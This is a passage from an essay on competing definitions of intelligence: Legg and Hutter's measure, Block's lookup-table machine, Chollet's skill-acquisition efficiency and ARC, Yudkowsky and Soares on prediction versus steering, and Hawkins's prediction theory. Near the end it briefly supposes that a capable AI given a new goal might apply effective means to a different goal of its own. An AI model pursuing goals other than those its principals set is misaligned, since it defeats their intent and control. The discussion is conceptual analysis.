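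The formula can even rank a recogniser above a planner. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a simple program that records which rewards followed each action after each observation. It usually repeats the action that has brought the most reward and occasionally tries another at random. The program is model-free, meaning that it does not work out where an action leads, while Deep Blue chooses by searching. Yet the simple program scores higher, because it can learn something in a great many environments and Deep Blue can only play chess. Legg and Hutter add that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Search therefore does not by itself make a system good at achieving goals in general.

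Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. K also depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. In a language with chess built in, chess would take few bits to describe and Deep Blue would score much higher. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but they have no complete solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. Without Occam's razor, Legg and Hutter would need another reason for choosing these weights, and different weights could change which of two agents counts as more intelligent.

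### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that behaves intelligently but, he argues, has no intelligence. The machine is designed to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. McCarthy had mentioned a similar machine in passing in 1956.

The programmers first list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's remarks are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far and types the fourth sentence of one of them. If the programmers write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, the machine will sound like her. Block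 concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". It looks through its list for a match but never compares where different replies would lead, so it is not searching in the sense used here.

One objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what "intelligent" means. This is a good reply to someone who defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, but not to someone who treats sensible behaviour as evidence of intelligence. Since no real system could store the whole list, one that talks sensibly about anything for an hour must be doing something else.

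Another objection comes from Newell and Simon's view that an intelligent system has to avoid searches that grow exponentially. Block answers that this condition concerns what happens inside the system, so anyone who adds it has conceded his point. He also thinks the condition is ambiguous. A version of his machine might qualify if intelligence only requires postponing exponential growth for long enough, but people might not qualify if it requires avoiding that growth altogether. For example, a person who finds the shortest plan for six blocks in Blocksworld may be using a method that would take far too long for sixty.

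Legg and Hutter accept Block's example, writing that they do not care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of answers worked out in advance. Under their formula, a large enough finite table can come arbitrarily close to any agent's score, because total reward is at most 1 and complicated environments have tiny weights.

Much of this disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Block uses the word to mean having thought or reason, not the quality that one person has more of than another. Legg and Hutter measure how capable an agent is. A person could consistently hold that a table of all the answers would be extremely capable but would not think. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this when they say they have no problem with other people defining the word differently.

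Block's argument also does not show that intelligence requires choosing means. He thinks Martians could be intelligent even if their minds processed information very differently from ours. He says his machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps the use of general principles for learning and solving problems, but admits he cannot say exactly what this is. A trained network that relied on recognition might have enough of this richness, since it responds to inputs for which nobody wrote an answer. Block says in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had come into existence by cosmic accident, so the main problem is not that its answers are borrowed.

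### Chollet's measure

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives a different reason not to judge intelligence by skill. He argues that experimenters can give a system any level of skill by building in enough knowledge from the start or supplying enough training data. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. His measure accounts for the range of tasks, how hard it is to generalise to them, and how much prior knowledge and experience the system needed.

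Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays it brilliantly must have been good at learning, whereas a program may play brilliantly because its designers told it how. Researchers sometimes complain that critics deny that chess or draughts takes intelligence as soon as a computer can play it. Chollet replies that this complaint confuses a process with its product, because the researchers showed intelligence in writing the chess program, but the program itself need not have any.

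Chollet's measure differs less from Legg and Hutter's than it may seem, because their formula also gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly, since an agent loses reward while it is still learning. But their formula doesn't account for what the agent knew beforehand. If one program starts with a complete strategy for a game and another works out the same strategy in ten minutes, the first earns slightly more reward, which adds slightly more to its Υ. By Chollet's measure, the second is far more intelligent, and Block's machine, with every answer built in, has almost no intelligence.

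Legg and Hutter argue against including efficiency. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they write, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. This is a good reason not to count brain size or computing power, but a less persuasive reason to ignore how much experience a learner needs. If the rat learned algebra from one lesson and the human needed a hundred, many people would say the rat was more intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

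Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of one grid changing into another, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may only measure aptitude for this kind of puzzle. *PotARCin* (2026) notes that reasoning models now score close to the maximum on the first version of ARC, and asks whether solving a puzzle shows that a model has acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related cases.

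*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000, and treats this as support for Chollet's approach. But it compares performance with cost, which is a poor guide to efficiency as Chollet defines it, because a system that spends a lot of money on each answer may still need only three examples to learn the rule.

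His measure favors systems with world models, though it does not require a system to choose means. In the corridor example, the agent with a map needed fewer trips than the model-free agent to adapt to the new wall. But someone can infer the rule of a grid puzzle without choosing an action for its consequences, except perhaps in deciding which rule to try next. The games of ARC-AGI-3, in which the player also has to discover the goal, come closer to testing the choice of means.

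### Whether prediction and steering come apart

Yudkowsky and Soares separate prediction from steering because predictions have an objective standard of success. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a blue sky. If her score is the probability she gave to whatever happened, she does best by claiming to be certain of a blue sky. That scores 0.8 on average, while an honest forecast scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If her score is instead the natural logarithm of that probability, she does best by being honest. A forecast of 80 percent then scores −0.50 on average and a forecast of 90 percent scores −0.54, while a claim of certainty scores minus infinity if the sky is not blue.

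Two good predictors with the same information tend to make similar predictions, since both are getting closer to the same facts. Generals on opposite sides of a war, however, try to bring about different results even if both are good at their jobs. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training which makes a system more capable will improve its predictions but will not automatically make it steer towards what people want.

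Goals can vary freely, but once a goal is fixed, some means are better than others, as with the first move in the three-block problem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that you can teach someone to drive wherever they want to go. So the fact that goals do not converge is no reason to think that a system cannot learn which means are effective.

Prediction and steering are tasks, and a system may be able to do either one in more than one way. The distinction between them is therefore different from the distinction between recognition and means selection. A cook may predict that stew will get warmer because stew near a lit stove usually does, while an astronomer predicts an eclipse by calculation. A fire officer may steer his crew to safety by responding to a familiar pattern, while the chess engine Stockfish steers a game by comparing positions.

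Yudkowsky and Soares argue that effective minds must both predict and steer, citing a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Roughly, an agent that pursues some outcomes over others without wasting resources behaves as if it had probabilities for what will happen and a number for how good each outcome would be. Like Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models, this theorem does not show what the agent computes, because it describes only the agent's choices. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that real systems need not have separate parts for prediction and steering.

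They also argue that an extremely good predictor must do some steering. A physicist who wants better predictions has to design experiments, and may realise halfway through that she needs stronger magnets. Even deciding what to think about next is a choice of means. This argument is convincing for a system that has to find things out for itself, but less so for one that receives its data from others, because the people who ran the experiments may already have done the steering. A network that answers in one pass through fixed layers also has little chance to decide what to think about next, unlike a reasoning model that writes its thoughts down.

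Predicting a planner might also require planning. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that an AI that imitates a human choosing actions by their consequences must represent this way of choosing somewhere inside itself. This is plausible if the AI imitates perfectly and is too small to store every answer. It is not necessarily true of an imperfect imitator. A chess network, for example, could recognize patterns in positions well enough to copy most of the judgements of an engine that searches ahead, and make mistakes only where the familiar move fails.

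### Hawkins on intelligence as prediction

Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who turned to brain research, goes further and makes prediction the foundation of intelligence. In *On Intelligence* (2004), written with Sandra Blakeslee, he argues that the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what it will sense next. If someone moved the handle on your front door by a few centimetres, you would notice as soon as you reached for it, because your brain had predicted where it would be. Hawkins does not think intelligence has to show in behaviour, since a person can be intelligent while lying in the dark and thinking.

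This account is the closest of those here to the view that recognition is enough, because it bases predictions on how closely the present resembles stored patterns. Legg and Hutter would reply that intelligence without a goal has no practical consequences. They write that success in the real world requires an agent to be "more than an insightful spectator". They make this point against tests in which the agent answers questions but does not act on its surroundings. They also discuss tests of how well a program compresses text, which is mathematically equivalent to predicting it. One criticism they give is that a powerful compressor might not easily become a general-purpose AI.

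Language models have made that step look easier, since they learn mainly by predicting text and can then pursue goals that people describe to them. But companies also train the strongest models with rewards, and the large gains in planning came with models trained to write out their reasoning, so language models are not a clean test of Hawkins's view.

Hawkins also has to explain how predictions lead to choices. He suggests that the brain produces movements by predicting them. If it predicts the movement that usually comes next, the result is a habit. To produce a suitable new movement, the brain must base its prediction on the goal and on what the movement would achieve. That would already be choosing a means to a goal, so calling it prediction would not show that pattern recognition is enough.

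### Facing an unfamiliar goal

Suppose someone asks a chess program to lose as quickly as possible, or to give checkmate with a pawn. If prediction and steering are separable, the program can keep its predictions and change only its goal. Ruoss and colleagues' network comes close to this for the first goal. If it played the move with the lowest estimated chance of winning, it would probably lose quickly to an opponent who wants to win. Its estimates don't help with the second goal. A model that predicts the next position could serve both goals if something compared the predicted positions.

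If prediction and steering cannot be separated, a very good predictor will already have practice choosing means, and one might expect it to apply this skill to a new goal. But on Yudkowsky and Soares's view, it might apply the skill to a different goal instead. A failure to achieve the new goal could then mean either that the program cannot find effective means or that it is using effective means to pursue something else.

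If Hawkins is right, an intelligent system should know what to expect from each possible move. Whether it makes the right one depends on whether its predictions guide its choice. The other accounts also lead to different expectations:

| Account | What to expect of a highly intelligent system with an unfamiliar goal |
|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Success at most simple goals, once rewards have shown it what the goal is |
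| Chollet | Perhaps a poor start, then rapid improvement |
| Block | No particular level of success, because a system that thinks can still fail |

A high score does not show how a system will cope with a change that the test did not include. Arbital describes a program that has learned to play Pong, a video game in which the player hits a ball with a paddle. The program might choose each movement by predicting where the ball will go, or it might repeat movements that led to a win before. Either method could earn the same reward as long as the game stays the same. If the goal changed to missing the ball, a program that makes predictions could use them to move the paddle out of the way, while one that repeats past movements would keep hitting the ball until it had lost enough points to change its behavior.
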